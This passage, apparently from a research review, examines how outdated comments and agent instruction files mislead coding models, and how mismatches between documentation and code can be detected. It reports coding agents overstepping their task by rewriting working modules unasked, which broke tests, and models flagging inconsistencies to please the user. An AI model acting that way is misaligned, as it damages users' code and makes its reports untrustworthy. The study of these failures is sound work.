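The published figures also combine comments with function names. Names alone can mislead models. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed functions and variables but left the rest of the code unchanged, and the answers of several older models shifted towards what the new names suggested. Neither different prompts nor further training removed the effect. So deleting a stale comment won't help an agent much if the function's name repeats the same mistake.

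### Where does the contradiction take effect inside the model?

Abdelsalam and colleagues also traced how the changed word or piece of code affected the model's answer. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

These models process text through 28 or 32 layers. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads and updates these lists. In the early layers, the list for the word "even" represents little more than the word itself. In later layers, it also reflects the text before the word, and the lists for tokens after it, including those in the code, can depend on "even".

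The method has five steps.

1. The researchers take two prompts that differ in one place, such as "even" in one and "odd" in the other. Both must split into the same number of tokens, so that every token has a counterpart in the other prompt.
2. They run the model on both prompts and save its numbers for each token at each layer.
3. They run the second prompt again, but at one token in one layer they replace the model's numbers with those from the first prompt. The remaining layers then work as usual.
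4. They measure how far this moves the model from the second prompt's answer towards the first prompt's answer.
5. They repeat this for other tokens and layers, and then in the opposite direction.

Step 4 compares the scores that the model gives to the two possible answers. Suppose it scores "True" two points above "False" with the accurate comment and two points below with the false comment, a difference of four points between the runs. If a patch moves "True" from two points below "False" to one point above, it closes three of those four points, so its recovery score is 0.75. A recovery score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means this one replacement fully reproduced the other prompt's preference.

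Across 720 runs, the strongest effects appeared in three places.

| Place | Layer where the effect peaked | Typical recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

In one example, Qwen2.5 judged a function that tested whether a number was even, and the false wording used "odd". The effect appeared first at the word "odd", then at the `0` in the code's evenness check, and finally at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

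The high scores at the two ends follow almost automatically from the method. Replacing the numbers for "odd" in an early layer is nearly the same as replacing the word. The model takes its answer from the last token, so replacing that token's numbers in a late layer is bound to produce the other answer.

The middle row is more informative. In the Qwen2.5 example, the code was identical in both prompts, yet the false word had changed the model's numbers for the `0` enough to shift its answer. If other models work similarly, some of a comment's influence is no longer stored with the comment by the middle layers, which could help explain why telling models to ignore comments did so little when they had to answer at once.

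Only a few tokens carried the influence in this way, with a median of one per run. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest that a future tool could watch for such signals and warn when a model is relying on a misleading cue. Patching alone can't do this, because it requires a matching prompt without the contradiction, which an agent reading a real file doesn't have. It also shows only where the numbers are sufficient to change an answer, not which parts of the network produced them.

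### Why can a model's own tests miss the contradiction?

Programmers often rely on tests to catch a model's mistakes, but a model that has read a false comment may write tests that contain the same mistake. Abdelsalam and colleagues had the same four models write three checks for each function. When the words and the code agreed, 78% to 90% of the checks passed. The share fell to 50% to 71% when the researchers changed the words, and to 34% to 53% when they changed the code. Depending on the model and the kind of change, 18% to 42% of the checks tested for the result that the misleading words implied.

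Two tests for `find_user` illustrate what can happen.

```python
def test_unknown_user():
    assert find_user({}, 7) is None

def test_known_user():
    assert find_user({7: "Ada"}, 7) == "Ada"
```

The first test is based on the comment and fails because the function raises an error. The failure at least reveals the disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the comment or the code is wrong, so an agent might change correct code to make the test pass.

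Abdelsalam and colleagues scored such a test as incorrect because they measured correctness by what the code does. That is the right standard for predicting output. It is less clearly right for tests, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because nothing outside their functions defined the intended behaviour. If the intended result was `None`, the first test has found a real bug.

The second test passes whether the function is supposed to return `None` or raise an error, because it only looks up a user who exists. Up to 15% of the checks in the experiment were like this. When the test passes, nobody has a reason to recheck the function, so the contradiction stays in the file and the function appears verified.

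Measuring test coverage would expose the gap here, since the second test never reaches the `raise` statement, but this doesn't always work. Suppose a function returns `x > 0` but, according to its comment, should return `True` for any non-negative number. Tests with 5 and −5 run all of the code and pass, but they don't check 0, the only input on which the comment and the code disagree.

A false comment can also affect both the code an agent writes and the test for that code. An agent writing a caller for `find_user` might test it with a stand-in for the real function, a common way to test one piece of a program at a time. If the agent builds the stand-in from the comment, the stand-in will return `None` and the caller will handle that correctly, so every test will pass without revealing the mistake.

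Human review may not catch these mistakes. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers judged whether postconditions were correct, sometimes with an explanatory comment. The comments did not make the programmers more accurate overall. With comments that left out part of the condition, their odds of judging correctly were about 42% lower than with exact comments. They were also more confident than programmers who had no comment.

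### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

In tests by Lam and colleagues, false comments generally lowered the scores of larger models less. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost about half its score, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 15%. Abdelsalam and colleagues used models at the small end of that range because activation patching requires access to a model's internals and a lot of computation. The 39.7-point drop they measured is therefore a poor estimate for the models programmers now use as agents.

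In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested newer models on one of the two question sets that Lam and colleagues used. They replaced variable names with unrelated ones and rewrote programs without changing what they do, but did not add false comments. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.2% on the original programs, 98.4% after the renaming and 95.8% after the rewriting. GPT-5.2 also started at 99.2% but fell to about 76% in both cases.

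GPT-5.2's score fell to 79.6% when the original programs had different inputs, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4% and the smaller GPT-5 Nano reached 96.6%. A high score on familiar questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is following the code. Each model ran with its default settings, so some of the difference may come from how much it reasons before answering.

All three models did worse when the correct prediction was an error. On inputs that made a program raise an exception, GPT-5 Nano predicted the right exception 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 only 15%. The models may have supplied an output value instead because they were prompted for one. For `find_user`, a model that tends to predict an ordinary return value already leans towards the wrong answer, and the comment "Returns None" would push it further that way.

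The best current models can probably tell when a comment on a few lines of code is false if they work through the code. This is an extrapolation from tests of renaming and from older reasoning models, since neither Spiess and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues gave newer models false comments. All the experiments with false text also used short programs that the model could see in full. In a whole project, the code that would contradict a comment may be in a function the agent hasn't read.

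## What do coding agents do when written guidance and code disagree?

An agent working in a whole project must first find the relevant text and code, then decide which to follow when they conflict. Researchers have studied this decision mostly with instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and hardly at all with comments. How much their results apply to comments depends on why agents follow instruction files.

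### Which documentation do agents read?

In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) extracted 94,813 actions from 557 real coding sessions. Only 3.2% of these actions involved documentation files. Of those, 35.4% involved instruction files, 25.1% the agents' own working notes, and 1.3% API references. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the ambiguous files and no person checked its work.

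Agents usually opened documentation on their own initiative (70.2% of cases) and seldom because something had failed (7.5%). Gao and Chen saw no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document. After agents consulted documentation, their odds of running tests within the next three actions were about 61% lower, after adjustment for the stage of the task.

The study could not observe docstrings or the instruction files that the agent's software loaded automatically at the start, so it does not show how often agents rely on comments.

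### When the instruction file is out of date

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built a project whose style guide contradicted its code. In one version, the guide required amounts of money in whole cents, but the code used floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In another version, the guide required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. In all 39 trials across both versions, the agents followed the guide wherever it conflicted with the code.

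The researchers also measured the effect of a bad guide, with ten trials in each of three conditions. Agents wrote the better form 100% of the time when the guide required it, 33% when they had no guide and only the code to copy, and 0% when the guide required the worse form. By this measure, a team would do better to delete an outdated guide than to keep it.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) wrote 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, passing tests and a request for a new feature. In each project, the instruction file prescribed one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages where every module used Python's logging system. Other conflicts affected how the program behaved, such as how functions signalled errors. Each feature required four or five such choices,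 drawn from 16 kinds. For every kind, the file and the code swapped conventions in some projects, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, could not explain the result.

Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project four times. In two of the four runs, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, contained an extra sentence. That sentence directed the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

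| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 91.4% followed the code.

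Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict but still mostly followed the guidance file. In one reply it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict, but in a quarter of its runs it rewrote existing modules to match the file without being asked. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of these 20 runs. In one case, the agent had replaced a set of named values with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the set. Any other program that relied on those names would also have broken.

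The rise in reported conflicts is unsurprising, since the sentence included a request to report them. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the sentence's two halves. Having to list inconsistencies may make an agent examine them more carefully, and that alone might have prevented some of the rewriting.

Xu and Wu call the file stale, but the agents had little way of knowing that. The projects contained modules, tests and an instruction file, and the paper mentions no version history that would show which convention was newer. Following the file was therefore a defensible guess, even though it was wrong, but it is harder to defend rewriting working modules during an unrelated task.

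### When the existing code is out of date

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied the opposite case, in which the written rule was the current requirement and the existing code was no longer the pattern to follow. Their agents had to add an endpoint, an address where a program answers requests, to a small web service for managing tasks. The researchers chose six design decisions with two acceptable answers each, such as returning a task's identifier as the number `1` or the string `"1"`. Hidden tests accepted both answers, so the researchers could change the guidance without changing what counted as working code. They ran two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI, for a total of 5,625 runs.

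With no earlier endpoints to copy, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints used the other option, the agents followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 runs. They adopted the unusual option in 347 of 360 runs when three examples of it were in endpoints for tasks, the kind of object they were working on, but in only 13 of 360 when the three examples were in endpoints for projects.

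How much code influences an agent depends on where the code is in the project. This may help explain why agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' project copied the better practice only 33% of the time when there was no guide. But the two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

Zhu and colleagues then added a written rule to the task, for example that the new endpoint should return identifiers as strings and that this took precedence over the existing endpoints. They tested two of the design decisions with one Claude model and one GPT model. The agents followed the rule and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 without it. They succeeded in 60 of 60 runs with the rule in the instruction file, and in 60 of 60 with it in the task description. In four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, adding a rule to the instruction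 file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

"The code always wins" is the wrong policy when a team has decided to change what its code does. Suppose a user keeps Xu and Wu's sentence in a personal instruction file, and the user's team decides that new endpoints should return string identifiers, though every existing endpoint still returns numbers. If the agent followed the sentence, it would keep writing endpoints that return numbers, and each one would make the old practice look better established. Neither group of researchers tested this combination. If the team's rule also stated its own priority, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the agent would have two contradictory precedence rules and no obvious way to choose.

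The rule "the file always wins" also fails, because it produces the wrong convention every time in Xu and Wu's projects. Both papers show that agents will obey a written statement of precedence, whichever source it favors. Such a statement helps only if its writer knows which source is current. Xu and Wu knew because they had set up every project with an outdated file, and they limit their claims to that case.

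An agent may not be able to tell from a rule's wording whether the rule is current. Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions that an agent can check against the code, such as "We use print for progress messages". But "Use print() for progress messages" could be an outdated description of the code, or a new decision that programmers haven't yet applied to the old modules.

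Knowing which case is more common would help in choosing a default. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such configuration files had never changed after their first commit. They also cite a check of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files flagged for referring to missing code. Outdated files are evidently common, but neither figure measures how often a disagreement arises because the code is behind.

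A policy of following the code also depends on the agent understanding the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined statements that agents made while working on programming tasks, and found that 13.5% of claims about how existing code worked were wrong, compared with 5.5% of claims about what the task required. The agents mostly named the right functions and files but misunderstood how they behaved and interacted. The task descriptions were unusually detailed, which probably widened the gap. An agent is unlikely to confuse `print` with logging, but when behaviour depends on several functions in different files, an agent that follows the code is relying on its own interpretation of it.

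### Why do agents follow the written rule?

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message before the task, introduced as instructions that override the model's default behaviour. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, marked as instructions. The code arrives later as tool output, which the instruction hierarchy ranks below user messages. On this account, an outdated line in either file takes priority over the current code.

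From this explanation, Xu and Wu predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence given as an instruction could reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, but they would also hold if agents had followed the file for some other reason, because a model that obeys clear instructions will obey one about which source takes precedence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the sentence works than it is for why agents had followed the file.

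Agents may instead prefer explicit statements to examples. An instruction file states a rule, whereas code only shows what earlier programmers did. In some runs, Zhu and colleagues replaced the written rule in the task description with a short code example of the desired option. The example came in the same user message as the rule would have, so it should have had the same rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 30 runs with the rule but in only 8 of 30 with the example, so a high-ranking position was not always enough. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all 30 runs with the example. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the rule also claimed priority over the existing code and the example did not.

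The style guide in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment poses a different problem for the explanation. It was an ordinary project file called STYLE.md, which neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI loads as instructions. The agents presumably opened it with a tool, which would give it the same rank as the code, but they followed it every time. The user's request may have given the guide some authority. In an early version of the trials without a guide, the tasks still told agents to reread the missing file, so the tasks in the other trials may have referred to it too. Mohammadi and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the effect of authority from the effects of the text's form or the order in which the agents read the two sources.

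Agents may also follow convention files because they reasonably infer what the files are for. Teams write these files to describe how new code should look, and old code often hasn't been updated to match. An agent that had learned this from ordinary software projects would follow the file even without being trained to rank written guidance above code.

The subject of the rule matters too. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. The file had the same rank for all 16 kinds of choice, so rank alone can't explain the difference.

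There is still good evidence that how guidance is delivered makes some difference. *Harness-IF* (2026) measured how well 12 models followed 256 rules in coding tasks. In a comparison that balanced which rules appeared in which place, models followed rules from system prompts, project files and user instructions more reliably than rules from descriptions of tools and skills. However, that comparison set rules against other rules, not against code. Rank probably contributes to the behaviour Xu and Wu found, alongside explicit wording and the usual purpose of the file. Isolating its effect would require giving agents the same sentence once as an instruction and once as text in an ordinary project file, which none of these experiments did.

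### What do stale lines cost in real projects?

An instruction file can contain conventions, which can be outdated without being false, and facts, such as where the tests are, which become false when somebody moves a folder. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three such factual lines from active open-source projects for *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. Each had been correct until programmers moved the code, and each had remained through between 2 and 13 later edits to its file.

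Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, fixed 22 small bugs in these projects. The researchers left the line stale, removed it or corrected it, and changed nothing else. Over 732 runs, they recorded how often the agent used the old path.

| Stale line | Left stale | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
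| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents ignored the third line because none of the tasks required that file. They relied on the procedure most when they had little other information. When the bug report was vague, they looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the broken function, Haiku looked there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though Sonnet's report also named the function's current module.

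Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the line was correct, stale or removed, so a benchmark that counted only successful fixes would have shown no harm. But Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Removing the command didn't save any calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers found no clear difference in effort for Haiku or for the other two lines.

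The stale command also failed quietly. The old test folder was gone, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had piped its output through a second command that shows only the first or last few lines, and the system reported success because that second command succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs in which they had used an old path, mostly by searching the project. They mentioned the outdated line to the user in only 21 of those runs. They never suggested correcting it, and they did not edit an instruction file in any run. Leaving the file alone was reasonable, since the task was to fix a bug, but the next agent would encounter the same outdated line.

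Whether Sonnet told the user about the stale test command seems to have depended on when it found the problem. It usually did if it was checking its fix at the time, but never if it was reproducing the bug. In Xu and Wu's study, where the conflict concerned the code the agent was about to write, Claude Code reported it far more consistently, in 79 of 80 runs.

These facts are easier to check than conventions because the project contains the answer. If a folder doesn't exist, the line naming it is wrong, and a simple program can detect that without judging what the team intended.

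Agents may also follow written guidance less consistently in everyday work than in these experiments. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions from real projects against the code that agents had committed there. The average instruction had a compliance rate of 59.8%, but the median was 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others never. A language model wrote the small programs that did the checking, and only 71.3% of those in a hand-checked sample tested their instruction correctly. Some were too strict, and others could count irrelevant changes as compliance. The researchers also didn't record which instructions conflicted with existing code, so their results can't confirm or refute Xu and Wu's 90.1%.

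### Do these results carry over to comments?

Instruction files rank above code, but a comment has the same rank as the code it describes. If agents follow instruction files only because of their rank, a stale comment would have no advantage over the code below it. If explicit wording also matters, the comment would have some advantage, since "Returns None if the user is not found" is a plain statement and the `raise` line takes a little interpretation. The earlier tests on short programs suggest that explicit wording matters, because false comments misled models there even though they had the same rank as the code.

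Where guidance appears could affect how much it influences an agent. An instruction file is present in every session, whereas a comment has no effect until the agent opens its file. The comment is then right beside the code it describes. Zhu and colleagues found that nearby code had far more influence than similar code elsewhere, but they didn't test whether this holds for comments.

Almost nobody has published experiments on how coding agents handle stale comments in source files. Comment Bench, a deliberately small benchmark by Pizzol, gives an agent a task with a tempting wrong fix and changes only the comment across seven versions, one of which contradicts the code or the rule the code should follow. This is the right kind of comparison, but the benchmark is too small to reliably estimate how often stale comments mislead agents in ordinary projects.

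*Comment Traps* (2025) studied a related problem, defective code that a programmer has commented out. Explicitly telling AI coding assistants to ignore this code reduced the resulting defects by at most 21.84%. Xu and Wu's sentence had a much larger effect, but the two studies differed in their tools and tasks as well as their instructions. Xu and Wu gave agents a visible alternative to follow, while an instruction to ignore some text requires the model not to be influenced by something it has already read. The word "documentation" in Xu and Wu's sentence could include comments, but they tested it only on instruction files, and it may work less well on comments.

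Even if the sentence worked perfectly, whether it helped with `find_user` would depend on the task. It would help an agent writing a caller, which has to handle the `KeyError` that the code raises now. But an agent asked to repair `find_user` would keep the `raise` statement even if the comment described what the team had always wanted. The other half of the sentence is useful in both tasks, because reporting the disagreement lets someone who knows the history decide.

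## How can a mismatch between comment and code be detected?

An agent can report or work around a false comment only if it finds out that the comment is false. A detector is a program that compares comments with code and warns when the two don't match. Researchers have been building detectors for nearly twenty years. Early ones, such as iComment, handled only one or two kinds of rule.

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real mismatches that it flags. It is easy to raise either one by letting the other fall. For example, a detector that flagged every comment in a project would have perfect recall, but so many of its warnings would be wrong that developers would likely ignore them.

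### Checking one kind of claim at a time

Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012) built *@tComment* to check comments' claims about `null`, Java's counterpart of Python's `None`. The word appeared in about a quarter of the Javadoc comments in the seven projects they studied. The tool works in four steps.

1. It collects the parts of each Javadoc comment that describe a parameter or an exception and contain the word "null".
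2. It turns each one into a rule. If a word such as "not" or "never" stands within three words of "null", the method should throw an exception when it receives `null` for that parameter. If there is no such word, the method should run normally. If the comment names a type of exception, the rule requires that type.
3. A test generator calls the project's methods in random sequences, often passing `null`.
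4. The tool compares what happened with the rule and reports any difference.

For example, a comment in the date library JodaTime described one parameter as "the chronology to use, not null". A random test passed `null`, and the method ran without throwing an exception. JodaTime's developers resolved the mismatch by changing the comment.

The tool extracted 2,479 rules, but the random tests exercised only 433 of them. They produced 68 warnings, of which 29 (43%) were right. Warnings were right much more often when a method failed to throw an exception described in its comment (22 out of 30) than when a method threw one unexpectedly (4 out of 34). Some false alarms came from the tool's crude parsing of English. The phrase "if non-null" allows a parameter to be `null`, but the tool treated it as forbidding `null` because "non" appears beside "null". The researchers reported 16 of the mismatches,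 and developers had fixed five by the time of publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code.

@tComment would have skipped `find_user`, because it had no rule for return values.

*We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even narrower check, for whether a function named in a comment exists. The paper's tool, ReCite, scanned 2.27 million comments in the Linux kernel for names written like `foo()` and looked each one up in the code. When it found no match, it searched the version history for the commit that introduced the name. A language model then identified the function the comment referred to, and the tool followed that function through later renamings and removals.

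ReCite found 869 references to functions that no longer existed. The researchers submitted 75 patches, and the kernel's maintainers accepted 50. In 60.5% of cases the reference crossed from one file to another, so a detector that compared the comment only with the code beneath it would have missed the problem. One comment still named a function deleted in April 2010, and the deletion had also left behind a branch of code that could never run.

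This kind of lookup is reliable because it checks so little about the comment. ReCite won't detect a comment that names an existing function but describes it wrongly.

Language models have also made it easier to turn a comment into a rule. RustC4, a tool for Rust code, uses a model to extract constraints from the documentation, then checks the code against them with a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. According to *DocPrism* (Xu and Holmes, 2025), RustC4's precision is above 95%, but it covers only particular patterns in one language.

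### Learning from past changes

Other researchers train a classifier on examples instead of writing rules. A change-based classifier takes the old comment and the code before and after an edit, and predicts whether the edit made the comment false. Zhong and colleagues built one as the first part of CCISolver; the second part rewrites the comment.

1. Software compares the two versions of the code and marks each piece as kept, added, deleted or replaced.
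2. Neural networks convert the comment, the code and the marked changes into lists of numbers.
3. A classifier uses these lists to predict whether the comment still fits.
4. After each round of training, GPT-4o writes new examples that resemble some of the classifier's mistakes, and training continues with those added.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 89.54%, slightly better than earlier methods. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.) The method could catch a mismatch in `find_user` if a programmer replaced `return None` with `raise KeyError`. The marked change would show that `None` was removed from the code, while the comment still describes it as a return value.

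Such scores depend on the labels being correct, but Zhong and colleagues checked "inconsistent" labels in the standard dataset by hand and found that nearly half were wrong. A classifier trained on this data learns in part to predict whether a programmer will edit the comment, rather than whether the comment is false.

To clean the dataset, Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates, filtered out trivial edits with simple rules, and kept a remaining case only if at least two of three language models labeled it an inconsistency. This left 22,360 of the original 40,688 examples. Xu and Holmes point out that the usual labels also miss stale comments that nobody corrected, which are the cases a detector should catch.

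In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) gave two trained classifiers a harder test. They searched the histories of large Java projects for commits in which a developer corrected a false description without changing the code, and found 71 methods, each with a wrong and a corrected version of its documentation. When DocChecker read the documentation line by line, it flagged 96% of the wrong versions, but also 97% of the corrected ones. It never flagged a method's wrong version while passing the corrected one. C4RLLaMA, a language model with extra training for this task, had a precision of at most 53%, compared with about 50% for flagging methods at random.

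Kiecker and colleagues had to retrain both tools and adapt them to full Javadoc comments, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. They also gave the classifiers only one version of the code, so the results don't measure how well a classifier does when it is given the change.

An agent that has just edited `find_user` has both the old and new versions, so it could use a change-based classifier to find comments that its edit made stale. An agent that opens the file for the first time has only the current version unless it goes through the version history, and the edit that made the comment false may be years old.

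### Asking a language model directly

The simplest way to detect a mismatch is to show a language model a function with its comment and ask whether they disagree. Xu and Holmes tried this with Llama 3.1 70B on 52 Python functions, and the model flagged 94% of them. Only 12% of the flagged functions had a real inconsistency.

Xu and Holmes explain this by distinguishing three kinds of gap between documentation and code. An over-promise is a feature that the documentation describes but the code lacks. A direct mismatch is a contradiction between the two, as in `find_user`. An under-promise is behavior that the documentation leaves out. For example, a function in the text-recognition program Tesseract returns the value at a given position in a list, as documented, but first moves an internal marker to the start of the list. The model flagged this undocumented step as an inconsistency, though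 callers don't need to know about it.

Nearly every function has under-promises, because useful documentation is shorter than the code. A model that looks for differences will find one almost everywhere. Xu and Holmes also blame language models' tendency to go along with what the user seems to expect, and a request to identify inconsistencies suggests that there are some.

Telling the model not to report under-promises didn't help. Even with definitions of all three kinds of mismatch, it flagged 98% of the functions. Xu and Holmes's tool, DocPrism, instead has the model report under-promises and then discards them.

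1. The model receives the function, its documentation and a form to fill in.
2. It summarises the documentation, then the code.
3. It answers whether any core part of the documentation is missing from the code and, if so, lists the parts.
4. It answers whether the code correctly implements what the documentation mentions and, if not, lists the conflicting passages.
5. It answers whether the documentation leaves out some of the code and, if so, lists the omissions.
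6. An ordinary program deletes the answers from step 5 and reports the rest.

Each question is next to the space for its answer, so the model doesn't have to rely on a definition from earlier in the prompt. Xu and Holmes tested how much each part of the design contributed.

| Method | Functions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 94% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Definitions, with an instruction to omit under-promises | 98% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
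| Model labels each finding, program deletes under-promises | 48% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| DocPrism | 14% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The share of functions classified correctly rose from 14% in the second row to 94% in the last. The method in the third row did worse than DocPrism partly because the model labelled some under-promises as over-promises, so the filter didn't remove them.

Xu and Holmes used these 52 functions while designing DocPrism, so the last row probably overstates how well it works. But the average flag rate also fell from 92% to 16% on 1,491 functions in TypeScript, C++ and Java. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, it fell from 87% to 20% on the Python functions. Recall also fell somewhat, since a method that flags nearly everything catches nearly every real mismatch.

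### What a precision figure leaves out

In the broad evaluation of 1,615 functions in four languages, DocPrism flagged 15% of functions with a precision of 0.62. At these rates, an agent that runs it on a project with 1,000 documented functions would get about 150 warnings. About 93 would be right (150 × 0.62), and 57 would be false alarms.

The calculation can't show how many of the 850 functions without a warning have mismatches. For TypeScript, C++ and Java, Xu and Holmes checked only the functions that DocPrism had flagged. They checked every function only in their Python sample of 124, where DocPrism found 9 of the 14 inconsistent functions, a recall of 0.64. If recall were the same for the 1,000 functions, the 93 correct warnings would be 64% of about 145 mismatches, and the other 52 or so would be among the 850 functions without a warning.

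Fourteen cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, though. Finding 9 of 14 is compatible with a true recall from about 35% to 87%, so there could be as few as 14 hidden mismatches or as many as 170. An agent should therefore treat the lack of a warning as, at best, weak evidence that a comment is accurate.

The 93 correct warnings are also a reason to revise the rough guess, based on older counts, that a few comments in every hundred are wrong. Even without the missed cases, about 9% of these functions had documentation that disagreed with the code. Xu and Holmes defined disagreement broadly, including parameters missing from the documentation, wrong types and mismatched names. The 9% is also the share of functions with at least one fault, and a long docstring has many places to go wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of single false statements. But many of the faults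 were serious, and in TypeScript and C++ the most common kind was a description that contradicted what the code did.

About half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning, and 30% came from missing information about what another function did. In one case, the documentation said the code would print "bug information", and the code printed the result of `info()`. The model couldn't see `info()`, so it reported a mismatch. A coding agent could open that function, which should remove many false alarms of this kind. Newer models should also make fewer reasoning errors, since Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 are far weaker than the models that now run coding agents.

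The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini about the same methods, in one prompt whether the code and documentation were consistent and in another whether there was an inconsistency. When asked about consistency, the model flagged more methods and tended to cite style and missing error handling. When asked about inconsistency, it usually flagged a method only for a specific wrong word or line. With equal numbers of wrong and corrected descriptions, neither question produced a precision above 0.60, even when the model was given the whole surrounding class. When the researchers combined four such prompts by voting and required all four to agree, they caught only 10% of the real mismatches.

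Other software can make a model's judgement more reliable by checking it. *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* presents SmartComment, a tool for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The tool first uses program analysis to gather the relevant code and comments. A language model then simulates a conversation between a reviewer and a developer to find possible mismatches. To confirm a suspected mismatch, the tool generates variants of the program and compares them. SmartComment found 203 valid inconsistencies in 1,000 real contracts, with a precision of 79.9%. The program analysis raised the F1 score from 58.7% to 81.3%.

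### Turning the comment into tests

One of the mismatches that GPT-4.1 mini usually missed was in the Java library Apache Commons Lang. The documentation said the method `startsWithAny` was case-insensitive. The comparison was actually case-sensitive, but it happened several calls deeper, in code the model wasn't shown. Running the method on "HELLO World!" and "hell" reveals the mismatch, because it returns false where a case-insensitive method would return true.

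In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) made early use of language models to detect mismatches between comments and code. They first had three models write comments for 180 Java methods and checked all 540 comments by hand. They found an inaccurate statement in at least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3.5's and about a fifth of GPT-4's.

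They then tested whether existing methods could identify the inaccurate comments automatically, using 141 GPT-3.5 comments that they had been able to label with confidence. None of the nine methods gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments. Four were consistency detectors, including a prompt that asked the model whether the comment matched the code. With only 141 comments, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but it should have shown a difference if any detector worked well.

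One technique has a model write tests from the comment and the method's signature (its name, parameters and types). It hides the method's body from the model so that the tests reflect the comment and not the code. The model lists the behaviors the comment describes, in the form "when this happens, the method does that", and writes three tests for each. Software then runs the tests on the real code.

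The tests are often wrong themselves, so Kang and colleagues treat each result as a piece of evidence. Let *p* be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and *q* the chance that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by *p*/*q*, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7. A pass then raises the odds by a factor of about 1.3, while a failure cuts them to a third. Taking logarithms gives a simple score:

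score = passes − *w* × failures

*w* is the number of passes needed to offset one failure. In the invented example, it is a little over 4. On the real comments, the score worked best with *w* above 10. A high value makes sense because a comment with nine true statements and one false one counts as inaccurate, even though most of its tests will pass.

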